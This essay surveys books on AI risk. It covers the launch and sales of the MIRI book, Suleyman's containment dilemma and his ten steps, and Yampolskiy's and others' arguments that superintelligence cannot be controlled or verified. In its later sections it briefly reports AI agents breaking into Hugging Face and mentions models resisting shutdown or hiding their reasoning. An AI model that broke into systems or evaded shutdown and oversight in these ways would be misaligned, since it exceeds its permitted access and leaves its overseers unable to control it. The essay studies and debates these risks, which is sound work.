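MIRI's staff spent about eighteen months preparing the book and its launch, and they wanted to alarm people more than to make money. On his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander contrasts MIRI with campaigners who prefer gradual measures and think a moderate tone keeps academics, companies and officials willing to talk to them. MIRI thinks the public is tired of careful messaging and might turn against AI if someone made the case without hedging, which helps to explain the book's title.

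### The campaign

Soares announced the book on a web forum on 14 May 2025. He pointed out that, unlike much of what he and Yudkowsky had written, it would have a professional publisher. Little, Brown published it in the United States on 16 September at $30, and the British edition followed two days later.

Until then, MIRI mostly asked its supporters to preorder. Bestseller lists rank books by their sales in a single week, and four months of preorders would all count towards the book's first week. In August peterbarnett (2025), a MIRI employee writing in a personal capacity, explained in *Consider Preordering If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that American orders counted most, and that buying around ten copies was fine but the lists could penalise bulk orders of more than about fifty. peterbarnett also advised people to buy only copies that someone would read, because "we aren't trying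 to sell computer monitor stands!"

On the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares advertised two online events open to anyone who sent in proof of purchase. On 10 August Soares talked with Tim Urban, who writes the blog Wait But Why, and on 4 September both authors took questions.

MIRI also bought advertising and held a contest to design it. MIRI's *IABIED* (2025) offered up to four prizes of $1,000 for designs that could be used on a billboard in San Francisco, in the subways of Washington or New York, or elsewhere, such as on a T-shirt. MIRI told entrants that a good design was worth far more to the campaign than the prize, which it described as a thank-you.

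The interviews began around publication day. MIRI's *“If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies” release day!* lists a New York Times profile of Yudkowsky by Kevin Roose, an appearance on Roose's podcast, and Soares's appearance on *War Room*, the podcast of Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon. The Atlantic printed an edited excerpt from the second chapter. The authors later spoke to Ezra Klein, Sam Harris and the science broadcaster Hank Green, among others. MIRI (2025) puts the total audience for these appearances in the millions, far more people than can have bought the book.

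After the launch, MIRI asked supporters to post reviews on Amazon and Goodreads, make videos and consider buying a few copies as Christmas presents. It published discussion questions for reading groups and offered to help run the groups and possibly provide free copies. In September 2026, a year after publication, the campaign offered 1,000 free e-books.

### Who endorsed it

The book drew endorsements that were unusual for one with its title, from the Nobel-winning economist and former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, the geneticist George Church, Yoshua Bengio and the actor Stephen Fry. MIRI was especially pleased with the response from people who had worked in national security, including Jon Wolfsthal, who advised the Obama administration on nuclear security; Suzanne Spaulding, who ran the government's main cybersecurity agency; and Jack Shanahan, a retired general who was the first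 head of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center. MIRI also counts people with very different politics among the book's supporters, including Bannon, the television host Whoopi Goldberg and the liberal columnist Matt Yglesias.

Some of these people endorsed the argument, and others said only that it was worth considering. Church wrote that the book shows how people "can and should prevent superhuman AI from killing us all". Shanahan was sceptical that AI's present course would lead to extinction, but he allowed that his doubt might be a failure of imagination and thought the proposals deserved serious consideration. Bengio called the book's scenario thought-provoking and said that exploring such possibilities helps to bring out the risks. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, recommended it for understanding why many people consider superintelligence uniquely risky.

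The endorsements are weak evidence that the book is right, because MIRI chose whom to ask and publishers print only favorable replies on a cover. But they do show that prominent people outside the field were willing to have their names printed beside a prediction that everyone will die.

### Where it ranked

*If Anyone Builds It* reached number 7 on the New York Times combined print and e-book nonfiction list and number 8 on its hardcover nonfiction list. The hardcover list dated 5 October 2025, reproduced in the Bestseller Observatory's *Hardcover Nonfiction* (2025), placed it just below Jonathan Haidt's *The Anxious Generation*, a warning about smartphones and children that was in its 78th week on the list. LibraryAware's *New York Times Hardcover Nonfiction Bestsellers* (2025) shows that Haidt's book was still on the list a week later but Yudkowsky and Soares's was not, so theirs spent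 one week there.

The trade magazine Publishers Weekly bases its list on sales that the research company Circana collects from shops and wholesalers through the BookScan service. *If Anyone Builds It* didn't make the top ten in its launch week (Publishers Weekly, 2025). This doesn't contradict the Times list, because half of the Publishers Weekly top ten were cookbooks, diet books and self-help, which the Times ranks separately.

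| List | Sales in the week to | Place |
|---|---|---|
| New York Times, combined print and e-book nonfiction | 20 September 2025 | 7 |
| New York Times, hardcover nonfiction | 20 September | 8 |
| Publishers Weekly, hardcover nonfiction | 20 September | Outside the top 10 |
| New York Times, hardcover nonfiction | 27 September | Outside the top 15 |
| Publishers Weekly, hardcover nonfiction | 27 September | Outside the top 25 |
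| Publishers Weekly, hardcover nonfiction | 4 October | Outside the top 25 |

### How many copies?

Neither the publishers nor Circana has released a sales total. Before publication, the forum post *What are we doing about the MIRI book inbound?* repeated a chatbot's estimates that the book would sell 20,000 to 60,000 copies over its lifetime, or more than 100,000 if it became a breakout success.

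The Publishers Weekly lists allow an upper limit on launch-week sales of *If Anyone Builds It*, because they print the sales of other books. *History Matters*, a collection of essays by the historian David McCullough, ranked ninth that week. According to Publishers Weekly's *Hardcover Frontlist Nonfiction* (2025), it had sold 15,205 copies by the end of the following week, 5,988 of them in that week, so it had sold about 9,200 by the end of its first week. *If Anyone Builds It* ranked lower, so BookScan must have counted fewer than about 9,200 hardcovers, including preorders.

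According to Publishers Weekly, the book in 25th place sold 3,694 copies the following week and 3,735 the week after. *If Anyone Builds It* sold fewer in both weeks. The three weekly limits add up to about 16,600 American hardcovers at most in the first three weeks, and the real number could be a good deal lower. This total excludes e-books, audiobooks, foreign editions and all later sales. Audiobook sales might matter a lot for a book that depended so much on podcasts.

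Ranks are a poor guide to sales because they depend on what else came out that week. In the week to 6 September, the tenth-placed hardcover on Publishers Weekly's list sold 5,422 copies. Three weeks later, the tenth-placed book sold 11,524. The Times's rankings also differ from BookScan's. In the week to 27 September, the Times ranked Steven Pinker's new book 12th, although it was outside BookScan's top 25, and placed two books that BookScan ranked higher at 13th and 14th.

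### Did organised preorders inflate the rank?

MIRI is open about having organised them. In a March 2026 newsletter, it told its supporters that without their help "we might never have gotten on The New York Times bestseller list". It then asked them to give similar help to *The AI Doc*, a documentary in which Yudkowsky appears, by buying tickets for the opening weekend.

The figures suggest that MIRI is probably right about the preorders. The same forum post that carried the chatbot's guesses put them at about 5,000 some time before publication. If all of these were for American hardcovers, which isn't clear from the post, they made up more than half of the first-week total of under 9,200, leaving at most 4,200 other copies. The following week, a book that sold 4,181 copies ranked 11th on the Times hardcover list. So without the preorders, *If Anyone Builds It* might have ranked near the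 bottom of the list or missed it. This overstates the preorders' effect, because some of those buyers would have bought the book that week anyway.

The post also said that another 20,000 preorders would make the book number 1. That would probably not have been enough, because the actor Matthew McConaughey's *Poems & Prayers*, which took first place, sold about 37,000 hardcovers in its first week.

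Whether the campaign inflated the book's rank depends on who bought the copies, and there is no sign that thousands were bought only to sit in a warehouse. MIRI told people not to buy copies nobody would read, and the biggest order on record, fifty copies for a community space called Mox, was for people attending a signing with Soares. MIRI brought real purchases forward, which can earn a book the label "New York Times bestseller" without gaining it any more readers. A book that sells 12,000 copies in a year may well make the list if 5,000 of them sell in the first week, but it will never appear there if it sells a steady 230 a week.

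*If Anyone Builds It* dropped off the *Times* hardcover list after one week. This would be expected if many of the people most eager to read it had already bought it, but new books often last only a week on the list, with or without a campaign. At least eight books were new to the list of 5 October, and five of them were gone a week later, when Kamala Harris's memoir and several other big releases arrived. *If Anyone Builds It* had ranked highest of the five.

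### Other books about AI and technology

Asking for preorders is also normal. Gil Durán's *The Nerd Reich*, an attack on the politics of Silicon Valley's billionaires, entered the Times hardcover list at number 3, five places higher than *If Anyone Builds It*. In his newsletter of the same name, Durán thanked the people who had preordered the book and said the result was hard for a first-time author to achieve. His publisher got him onto national radio and television in launch week.

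Paul Kingsnorth's *Against the Machine*, a broader warning about technology that came out a week after *If Anyone Builds It*, sold 4,181 copies and came in at number 11. The publishers of *The Coming Wave*, *Nexus* and *Empire of AI* advertise all three as New York Times bestsellers too. The label means only that a book made one of the lists at least once, so it doesn't show which of these books sold most.

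On this evidence, *If Anyone Builds It* had a good launch for a small nonprofit's book about human extinction. It wasn't a publishing phenomenon like Haidt's book, which also warned about a technology and was still outselling most new hardcovers a year and a half after it came out.

### Later editions, and what it cost

The book did better with editors choosing the year's best books than with many of its reviewers. The New Yorker, The Guardian and Audible all included it in their selections for 2025. Its British publisher also lists it as a New Statesman book of the year on the audiobook's page, although that magazine's review was hostile.

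By March 2026 the book had appeared in Spanish, Italian and Bulgarian. Dutch, Brazilian Portuguese and Japanese editions were due that spring, and MIRI expected German and Mandarin ones later in the year. MIRI sees the translations as a step towards the international agreement it wants, which would need support well beyond English-speaking countries. Vintage scheduled the British paperback for 17 September 2026, at £12.99. Its subtitle, "The Case Against Superintelligent AI", is milder than the American "Why Superhuman AI Would Kill Us All".

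Before publication, the authors warned that they would never "see a dime" unless the book did far better than they expected. At the end of 2025, MIRI reported that producing and promoting it had cost far more than it had brought in. The sales limits above may explain the loss. Even if the book sold 16,600 hardcovers in three weeks, a 15% royalty on the $30 cover price would come to about $75,000. MIRI had roughly seven people working on communications that year, and their salaries alone would have cost several times as much.

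MIRI hasn't published a separate budget for the book. It expected to spend about $7.1 million in total in 2025, which was within its usual range. The campaign therefore seems to have replaced other work more than it added to MIRI's spending. When a commenter on its fundraising appeal asked for the costs and results of past projects, a MIRI employee, speaking personally, called the book "a slam dunk" but gave no figures.

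That appeal was MIRI's first in six years. MIRI sought $6 million, including $1.6 million in matching funds, to build its reserves and hire more people. It later announced that it had raised just over $1.8 million and secured all the matching money, which left it well short of the target. It expanded anyway, and by March 2026 its communications team had grown from five people to thirteen.

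## What dangers do technology executives and public figures describe?

MIRI had to campaign to get its warning noticed, but five other books about AI came mostly from people who were already famous or had held senior jobs at the companies that build it. Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, wrote *The Age of AI* (2021) with the computer scientist Daniel Huttenlocher. *Genesis* (2024), published a year after Kissinger's death, is by Kissinger, Schmidt and Craig Mundie, a former head of research and strategy at Microsoft. Mo Gawdat, a former executive at Google X, Google's laboratory for speculative projects, wrote *Scary Smart* (2021). Mustafa Suleyman of DeepMind wrote *The Coming Wave* (2023) with Michael Bhaskar, and the historian Yuval Noah Harari wrote *Nexus* (2024).

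Most of these authors worry more about what people and governments will do with AI, and how much they will hand over to it, than about a machine that turns on humanity.

### Decisions nobody can explain

One of the main examples in *The Age of AI* is an antibiotic. Researchers at MIT trained a neural network on about 2,000 molecules, then had it search 61,000 others for one that would kill bacteria, wouldn't be toxic and didn't look like any existing antibiotic. It found one, which they named halicin. The network had learned some pattern linking molecules to their effects, but its output didn't show the chemists what the pattern was.

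A laboratory can test a drug that an AI suggests, but Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher worry about decisions that nobody can test first. Once a system outperforms officials at some task, ignoring its advice starts to look negligent. The officials then follow advice they can't check, and voters can't find out why the government acted as it did.

They think the effect on war is worse. Nuclear deterrence worked partly because each side could count the other's missiles and knew roughly what they would do. An AI weapon is largely software, which its owner can hide and copy in minutes, and even the owner may not know how it will behave against an enemy's system. Neither side can then judge the balance of power. AI also works faster than people, so a government that waits for a human decision may fear losing to one that doesn't. The authors want rival powers to discuss limits before a crisis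 and to keep nuclear weapons under human control.

They start from the idea that Yudkowsky and Soares call "grown, not crafted", but the danger they describe doesn't require the machine to want anything. The argument is stronger for war than for most other uses. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone knew how it worked, which was reasonable because they could see the results. But nobody can test an AI's advice by running a nuclear crisis a thousand times.

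*Genesis* considers what happens when the advice is good. The authors imagine a machine with expert knowledge of every field, which no human adviser has had. Leaders might keep the formal power to decide but lose the ability to judge what they are deciding. The authors ask whether people should change themselves to keep up, perhaps by linking their brains to computers, or make the machines more human. They prefer to start with the machines, which would learn the unwritten rules people live by and a shared definition of human dignity.

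This danger grows as AI improves, so better engineering wouldn't remove it. But it is hard to say when relying on a machine becomes surrendering to it, because people can rely on a machine and stay in control, as pilots do when they fly by instruments in cloud.

### Machines that learn from us, and networks that don't need us

Gawdat thinks three things are inevitable: AI will keep advancing, it will become far more intelligent than people, and bad things will happen. He argues that nobody will stop, because every company and country fears that a rival would carry on. He also expects attempts to control the resulting AI to fail, so the outcome depends on the machines' values, which he thinks they will learn as children do, by watching how people behave. He compares them to Superman, who might have become a villain if a different couple had raised him. His remedy is for ordinary people to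 treat each other and the machines more kindly, especially online.

Language models do learn from what people write, which gives Clara Collier some hope too, but Gawdat overrates one person's influence. Someone who posted a hundred kind thirty-token messages every day for a year would write about 1.1 million tokens, or one nine-millionth of a ten-trillion-token training set. The engineers who choose the data and decide which answers to reward have much more influence. And as Yudkowsky and Soares argue, understanding kindness would not make a system kind.

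Harari's *Nexus* is about how information holds societies together. Churches, states and newspapers have always needed people to make decisions, because a printing press can't decide what to print. Harari argues that AI can decide, and so can become a member of an information network in its own right. His main example is Facebook in Myanmar in 2016 and 2017. The company wanted users to spend more time on the site, and its algorithms learned that outrage kept them there. Although nobody at Facebook had chosen to promote hatred, the algorithms recommended hateful posts about the Rohingya, a Muslim minority, before and during the army's campaign of killing and expulsion.

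Harari argues that democracies survive because elections, courts and a free press can correct mistakes, which gets harder when algorithms make decisions that nobody can explain. Dictators are vulnerable in a different way, because they may come to rely on AI for information. Harari imagines an AI warning a dictator that his defence minister is planning a coup. If the dictator has no one else to ask, the AI in effect chooses who holds office. Harari wants companies to be held responsible for what their algorithms do, and a ban on bots that pose as people.

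The Myanmar case is good evidence that a fairly simple algorithm can do serious harm while optimizing for the goal its makers set. It is weaker evidence for a network that runs without people, because people wrote the posts, soldiers did the killing, and Facebook chose the goal and employed very few moderators who could read Burmese.

### The dilemma in The Coming Wave

Suleyman gives the fullest account of why nobody can simply stop. In the extract *FROM THE PAGE* (2025), he defines containment as the ability to "control, limit, and, if need be, close down technologies" at any stage. His first chapter is called "Containment Is Not Possible" and his second-to-last "Containment Must Be Possible". He admits that the book may feel contradictory and says this is the most honest view of the situation.

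Suleyman writes, in an opening passage reprinted in Porchlight Books' *The Coming Wave* (2024), that almost every important technology gets cheaper and easier to use, then spreads, and that its inventors soon lose control of it. Edison, for example, meant the phonograph for recording people's thoughts and helping the blind, and was horrified when most people wanted to play music. Suleyman expects AI and synthetic biology, the engineering of living things, to spread the same way. He thinks four features make them harder to contain than earlier inventions: they have many uses, improve very quickly, increasingly work without supervision, and let a small group do disproportionate damage.

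Incentives also drive the technology's development. Governments fear falling behind rivals, companies expect enormous profits, and researchers want to publish and to be first. Societies need the technology too, for example to treat disease and cope with climate change. If one company or country drops out, the others continue.

Suleyman argues that if the technology spreads freely, someone will eventually use it to cause a catastrophe. His worst example is an engineered virus that kills half of the people it infects and could cause more than a billion deaths within months. But to prevent this, a government would have to watch every laboratory and computer, which he considers another kind of catastrophe. In its summary on Penguin's *Michael Bhaskar* page, the publisher asks whether there is "a narrow path between catastrophe and dystopia".

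Some invented figures show how the first danger leads to the second. Suppose 100 laboratories can make such a virus, and each has a 1-in-10,000 chance of releasing it in any year. The chance of a release that year is about 1%. If the equipment becomes cheap enough for 100,000 groups, each just as careful, there will be about ten releases a year. To get the risk back to 1%, governments would have to prevent 999 out of every 1,000 of those releases. They probably couldn't do that without extensive surveillance.

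Suleyman thinks stopping all research wouldn't solve the problem, because a society without new technology would be poor and exposed to other disasters. According to the review in Diplomatic Courier, his three choices are to halt progress, let it run or contain it. He picks containment because he rejects the other two, so much of his case depends on whether he can show that containment would work.

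### Do the ten steps answer it?

His last chapter proposes ten steps, which he pictures as circles that widen from the engineers to the whole of society.

| Step | What Suleyman proposes | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Technical safety | A research programme on the scale of Apollo, a minimum share of budgets for safety, a dependable off switch | Methods that nobody has yet |
| 2. Audits | Outside access to AI systems, and teams that attack them to find faults | Companies letting the auditors in |
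| 3. Choke points | Using the few firms that make advanced chips to slow development | Advanced chips staying scarce and necessary |
| 4. Makers | Developers who build in controls from the start, and critics who join them | Critics keeping their independence |
| 5. Businesses | New kinds of company that tie profit to a social purpose | Owners accepting lower returns |
| 6. Government | Licences, in-house expertise and a tax on automation | Competent, stable states |
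| 7. Alliances | A treaty like those on nuclear weapons, and an international audit authority | Rivals trusting the inspections |
| 8. Culture | Developers who admit failures and share the lessons | Companies publishing what embarrasses them |
| 9. Movements | Public pressure on everyone involved | People acting before a disaster |
| 10. Coherence | Measures that reinforce one another | The other nine |

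Many of these steps are sensible, and a world that had taken all ten would be safer. But steps 5 to 7 ask companies and states to do what the earlier chapters say their incentives prevent. The Yale law professor Scott Shapiro (2023) made this point in *The Coming Wave by Mustafa Suleyman review*, published in The Guardian. Suleyman wants AI companies to spend 20% of their research budgets on safety, but Shapiro finds no explanation of why they would take that money away from getting products to market, or of how anyone would enforce the treaty.

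Suleyman's own career supports the objection. He told the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice nonprofit, that DeepMind's founders had made an ethics and safety board a condition of selling to Google. They later tried to turn DeepMind into a company with a legal duty to consider everyone its work affected. Google also spent two years setting up an outside ethics council, which collapsed within about a week because of a dispute over one member's views on gay and transgender people. Google's parent company then backed away from the new legal structure too. These early versions of steps 2 and 5 failed even though the company was rich and its managers were sympathetic. When the interviewer asked what might work instead, Suleyman said he was "really stuck".

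Of these steps, choke points best fit the dilemma because they don't need everyone's agreement. The United States had already restricted sales of advanced chips to China. But Suleyman accepts that choke points only delay the danger. He said in the same interview that GPT-3 had 175 billion adjustable numbers in 2020, but that a model three years later needed only about 2 billion to match it. He expected freely available models to stay two or three years behind the best ones. If so, a limit on chips delays a dangerous ability by a few years, and the other steps have to work within that time. Chip limits also do little to control cheap biology laboratories.

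Carl Mitcham and Lukas Fuchs, in Issues in Science and Technology's *AI’s Wave*, criticize Suleyman's first step more harshly. Apollo was a difficult engineering project, but everyone could tell whether an astronaut had reached the moon. They think AI safety is more like ending poverty, where people can't agree on what the problem is. They call many of the proposals naive and note how often Suleyman writes about what "we" must do. Suleyman concedes that no such "we" exists yet, and his ninth step is to build one. In Joint Force Quarterly, an American military journal, Khooshabeh and Underwood (2025) question his reliance on stronger nation-states, since the technology is spreading power away from them.

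Suleyman's steps also bring back some of the surveillance he wants to avoid. Licences and audits are mild, but Shapiro quotes Suleyman as saying that preventing the spread of these technologies will mean "real censorship, possibly beyond national borders". Suleyman doesn't say how much control would be too much. He says that the narrow path "must be walked forever", but even a small chance of stepping off it each year adds up over time.

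Some of Shapiro's other objections have held up less well. He thought AI progress might stall, as it had before, and give society time to adapt. Three years later, according to *Microsoft AI chief* (Herrera, 2026), OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Shapiro also expected law and public disgust to slow the worst uses, and cited the Chinese scientist who went to prison for editing the genes of twin girls. But a terrorist wouldn't make the work public, as that scientist did.

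Events in 2026 also tested the claim that incentives keep companies from stopping. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that, within nine hours on 12 September, the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed slower development, even at some cost to growth. That is more than one would expect from Suleyman's account of incentives. Ten days later, though, people in the industry told Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, that the race might be impossible to reconcile with safety. Herrera adds that AI executives have suggested companies would need the government's consent to slow down together without breaking competition law. So incentives can weaken when enough people are frightened, but it is much easier for companies to agree publicly to slow down than to do it.

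Other reviewers were kinder. Publishers Weekly called the book a "shrewd debut", and Diplomatic Courier's reviewer thought the ten steps generally sensible. Penguin Random House quotes the historian Niall Ferguson, who called it the book on AI "you cannot afford not to read". Even Shapiro found Suleyman compelling on the promise and danger of the technology, and more reviewers were persuaded by his account of the problem than by his solutions.

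### What if the machines obeyed?

Several of the dangers that technology executives and public figures describe would remain even if engineers solved alignment and every AI did exactly what its user intended. Most of the argument in *If Anyone Builds It* would no longer hold, but the danger Suleyman describes might get worse, because AI would also do what a terrorist intended. Generals would still have weapons that the other side couldn't count. Leaders would have even more reason to follow AI advice they didn't understand, and a dictator with fully obedient machines would no longer need the loyalty of soldiers.

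A worldwide ban on superintelligence would leave most of the dangers in these books in place, since they come from systems that exist or soon could. That also makes the books easier to believe than the extinction argument, because Facebook's role in the violence in Myanmar is documented and nobody has seen a superintelligence. But the evidence supports a smaller claim than extinction. Misuse could kill a great many people and dependence on AI could end self-government, but neither would usually kill everyone or rule out recovery.

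Gawdat is an exception. Like Yudkowsky and Soares, he expects a superintelligence and thinks its values will decide what happens, but he is much more hopeful about where those values will come from. Harari's Myanmar example is also partly an alignment failure, because Facebook's algorithms did what the company had asked for but produced a result it hadn't wanted.

Suleyman focused on misuse partly because he thought it was a more persuasive concern to raise with policymakers. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he called the "obsession with superintelligence" a distraction that had put them off, and said national security officials listened when he talked about bad actors instead. He also expected misuse sooner, within a few years, and thought a model acting on its own was a worry for about a decade later. He said he didn't expect an intelligence explosion.

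He has since moved closer to the older argument. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025), he asks how anyone could contain or align a system designed to keep getting smarter than people, and says nobody he has met has a reassuring answer. By September 2026 he was describing advanced AI as a possible "new silicon species" that could compete with people, according to Eastern Eye's *AI Could Become a ‘New Silicon Species’, Says Mustafa Suleyman* (2026).

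### Do the authors recommend what suits them?

Suleyman published *The Coming Wave* while running Inflection, a chatbot company that had raised more than a billion dollars. He had founded it in 2022 with others, including Reid Hoffman, who later wrote the optimistic *Superagency*. Suleyman doesn't support a moratorium, and Shapiro noted in passing that Suleyman had just started an AI company. He also thinks critics should become builders and companies should eventually stop giving away their most powerful models. These positions would all help a well-funded company with a closed model.

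Suleyman himself told 80,000 Hours that his view on free models was "a bit of a total conflict of interest" and that he hoped other people would make the argument too. He defended his own company, Inflection, by saying that if it stopped, others would build the same models anyway, and that taking part had got him a seat at the White House when seven companies signed voluntary safety commitments. That defence follows from what he says about incentives, but any competitor could use it, including the most reckless.

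Suleyman's later actions are a better test than his motives. In 2023 he said two abilities should make developers pause, acting without supervision and self-improvement. He said Inflection was working on neither and wasn't trying to build a superintelligence, and that he would step back from both abilities when it became necessary. In 2024 he moved to Microsoft, whose contract with OpenAI at first barred it from pursuing AGI. After the two companies renegotiated, he announced a superintelligence team in November 2025. In Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025), he said performance gains would come from AI that improves itself, one of the two abilities he had named in 2023, and that "we are also pursuing RSI [recursive self-improvement], and we should".

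In his essay, he defends himself by proposing systems that specialise in fields such as medicine, with strict limits on acting alone, which he says would be easier to contain than a general superintelligence. Microsoft's diagnostic system, for example, solved 85% of a set of very hard published cases, against about 20% for doctors. The idea is reasonable, but a system doesn't need to improve itself to diagnose patients, and he published the essay on the day he told Axios "We are accelerationists".

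In December 2025 he also promised that Microsoft wouldn't continue with a system that might "run away from us", according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Pledges to Create ‘Human Aligned’ Super Intelligence* (2025). A year later he went further, saying that companies that can't align an AI "should stop entirely", in an interview reported by The News International's *Microsoft executives draw a red line on how much control AI should* (2026). Neither Schmidt nor Kissinger wrote anything as strong about stopping. But he hasn't said what result would count as failure, or let anyone outside Microsoft decide.

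In September 2026, Suleyman partly followed his own proposals. Bishop (2026) reported in *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown* that Microsoft had published a draft code forbidding its models to resist being shut down or to hide their reasoning. Suleyman also called for companies to tell responsible outsiders how capable their models are, which is close to his second step. The code governs how the models behave but doesn't slow their development. When Herrera asked whether Microsoft would join a safety pact with other companies, Suleyman wouldn't say. Constantin (2026) reported in *Microsoft AI chief says Anthropic is wrong about Claude* that he said the same week that the way Anthropic trains Claude could make AI impossible to control. He may be right, but Microsoft competes with Anthropic.

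None of this shows that he is insincere. Semafor's *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge* describes his concern as genuine and notes that he was talking about these risks long before ChatGPT. It also notes that Microsoft's customers want reliable software more than superintelligence, so caution is good for business too. His record is consistent with believing in the danger and settling each time on a remedy his company could accept. It is also decent evidence for his book's claim about incentives, since they seem to have influenced even him.

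Schmidt's interests are wider. From 2018 to 2021 he chaired a US government commission on AI, which urged Washington to spend far more on the technology to stay ahead of China. CNBC reported in 2022 that he and funds connected to him had kept investing in AI companies during that time. *The Age of AI*, which he co-wrote, warned that AI weapons could make war harder to prevent. He later founded a company to build military drones that use AI, and in July 2025 his company Swift Beat agreed to supply Ukraine with hundreds of thousands of drones. He is selling one of the things he warned about, although he and his co-authors never called for a ban on such weapons and he can answer that Ukraine was defending itself against an invasion.

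Some of Eric Schmidt's advice seems to conflict with his interests as an investor in AI, which suggests that he cares about more than his returns. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), he, Dan Hendrycks and Alexandr Wang argued against an American crash programme to build superintelligence. They expect that rivals would sabotage any country's attempt to dominate the world through AI, perhaps by attacking its data centres, and they want governments to treat that threat as a form of deterrence.

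Harari doesn't run an AI company, yet he shares Suleyman's fears about states and concentrated power, so running one can't be the only reason people hold them. But in March 2023 Harari signed the open letter asking for a six-month pause, the kind of measure that Suleyman, who was running an AI company, declined to support that autumn.

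## Why do other safety researchers and advocates say advanced AI cannot be controlled?

Suleyman thinks containment must be possible, although he can't say how. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, thinks nobody will ever control a superintelligence. Darren McKee, James Barrat and Geoffrey Hinton make the weaker claim that nobody knows how to control one yet and people may build one before they find out. Slowing development helps if people only need more time, but it just postpones the problem if control is impossible.

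### What Yampolskiy means by control

Yampolskiy's *AI: Unexplainable, Unpredictable, Uncontrollable* (2024) has chapters on each word in its title and on related limits such as unverifiability, according to Courthouse Library's catalogue entry, *AI*. His earlier paper *On Controllability of AI* (2020) had already set out the book's central argument. Taylor & Francis, the book's publisher, repeats the paper's conclusion almost word for word in its announcement, *There is no Proof that AI can be Controlled*.

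Yampolskiy defines the control problem as how people can "remain safely in control while benefiting from a superior form of intelligence". He studies only the hardest case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, because a method that worked there would also work on easier ones. But people might fail to control the hardest case and still control the others. He calls a program that plays tic-tac-toe fully controllable, for example, because programmers can verify its code.

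He distinguishes four kinds of control, using a self-driving car as his example.

| Kind of control | What the car does when a passenger says "Please stop the car!" |
|---|---|
| Explicit | Stops at once, even in the middle of a highway |
| Implicit | Stops at the first safe place, perhaps on the shoulder |
| Aligned | Guesses that the passenger needs a restroom and drives to the next rest stop |
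| Delegated | Doesn't wait for an order, and stops at a gym because the passenger could use a workout |

Yampolskiy argues that none of the four gives people both safety and control. A car that obeys every order will obey foolish or murderous ones, and people no longer control a car that always acts on its own judgment of what is best. Implicit and aligned control trade some safety for some control. He doesn't think merging people with machines would help either, because the human brain would slow the combination down and eventually drop out of it.

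This shows that nobody can have total control and total safety at once, but people often accept some of each. For example, a patient under anaesthetic can't direct the surgeon, but agreed to the operation beforehand. Yampolskiy accepts that a mixture of control and safety could be very beneficial and carry only limited risk.

His proof that explicit control is impossible uses a single order, "Disobey!" Whatever the AI does, it fails to carry out the order, so he concludes that nobody fully controls it. But this only shows that no AI can carry out every conceivable order. A pocket calculator can't divide by zero, and people still consider it under control.

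### What the impossibility results rule out

Yampolskiy takes much of his evidence from theorems in other fields. He reasons that if controlling AI requires solving a smaller problem that mathematicians have proved unsolvable, then nobody can control AI.

Some of these theorems are about human values. Kenneth Arrow proved that no voting system based on ranked choices can meet all of a short list of reasonable conditions, so there may be no perfect way to combine everyone's wishes into goals for an AI. Roger Conant and Ross Ashby proved that the simplest optimal regulator of a system must be a model of that system, and Yampolskiy says people can't model a superintelligence. Löb's theorem may prevent an AI from proving that its own successor is safe.

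These theorems rule out only perfect solutions. Arrow's 1951 theorem, for example, shows that no ranked voting system can meet every fairness condition he set, but countries still hold elections with imperfect systems. Yampolskiy therefore has to show that controlling AI requires perfection. He argues that when human extinction is possible, "there is no such thing as partial safety", and that every security system eventually fails.

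But how soon a safeguard fails matters a great deal. If it fails once in a thousand years on average, people have about a 90% chance of getting through a century. If it fails once in a million years, they have a 99.99% chance. Yampolskiy also writes that "we can make AI safer in proportion to our efforts", which makes sense only if partial safety is worth something.

He offers a short proof that nobody can predict a superintelligence. Anyone who could predict all its decisions could make the same decisions, and so would be just as intelligent, which contradicts the definition. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, a 2026 paper, uses theorems by Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing to argue that sufficiently powerful AI will be unpredictable. Both arguments may be right about individual decisions, but people can control a system without predicting every one. The chess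 program Stockfish's next move is hard to predict, for example, but it predictably won't move a rook diagonally, because its programmers let it choose only from legal moves.

### Does "no general method" mean "no safe system"?

The most relevant theorem here is Turing's 1936 proof that no method can tell, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually halt or run forever. If someone wrote a checker that did this, a programmer could write a program that runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts. The checker would be wrong about that program, so no such checker can exist.

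The same kind of proof applies to safety. In *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016), Alfonseca and colleagues suppose that people have written a perfect set of control strategies, and ask whether they could then guarantee containment. The proof uses a program that runs another program and then harms people if that other program halts. To decide whether the combination is harmful, a checker would have to decide whether the other program halts. Rice's theorem extends this limit to any question about what a program does, unless the answer is the same for all programs. So no checker can correctly decide, for every possible AI, whether it is safe.

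Turing's theorem rules out only a single method that can decide, for every program, whether it halts. It doesn't show that every AI is unsafe, or even that nobody can prove a particular one safe. People can still prove whether some programs halt. For example, a program that starts with any positive whole number, subtracts one at each step and halts at zero will always halt, because the number keeps getting smaller and can't pass zero. Another program searches for a cube that is the sum of two smaller cubes, a fourth power that is the sum of two smaller fourth powers, and so on, and halts if it finds one. For more than 300 years nobody knew whether it would halt, until Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's last theorem in the 1990s, which means that it never will.

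Melo, Máximo and colleagues agree in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024) that no method can test an arbitrary AI for alignment, but they think people can build a provably aligned one from parts with proven properties. Engineers can't test a finished model on every input, because even a 38-character message, at eight bits per character, has about 3 × 10⁹¹ possible versions, more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

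Melo and colleagues suggest adding a judge, a program that approves or rejects each output. The system replaces any rejected output with one that the judge accepts, so its final output always satisfies the judge, even if nobody understands the model. This works only if the model finishes its calculation. A network with a fixed number of layers always finishes, but an agent might not, because it runs the model repeatedly. Approving each of an agent's steps also isn't the same as approving the whole sequence. Melo and colleagues would therefore also limit the number of steps.

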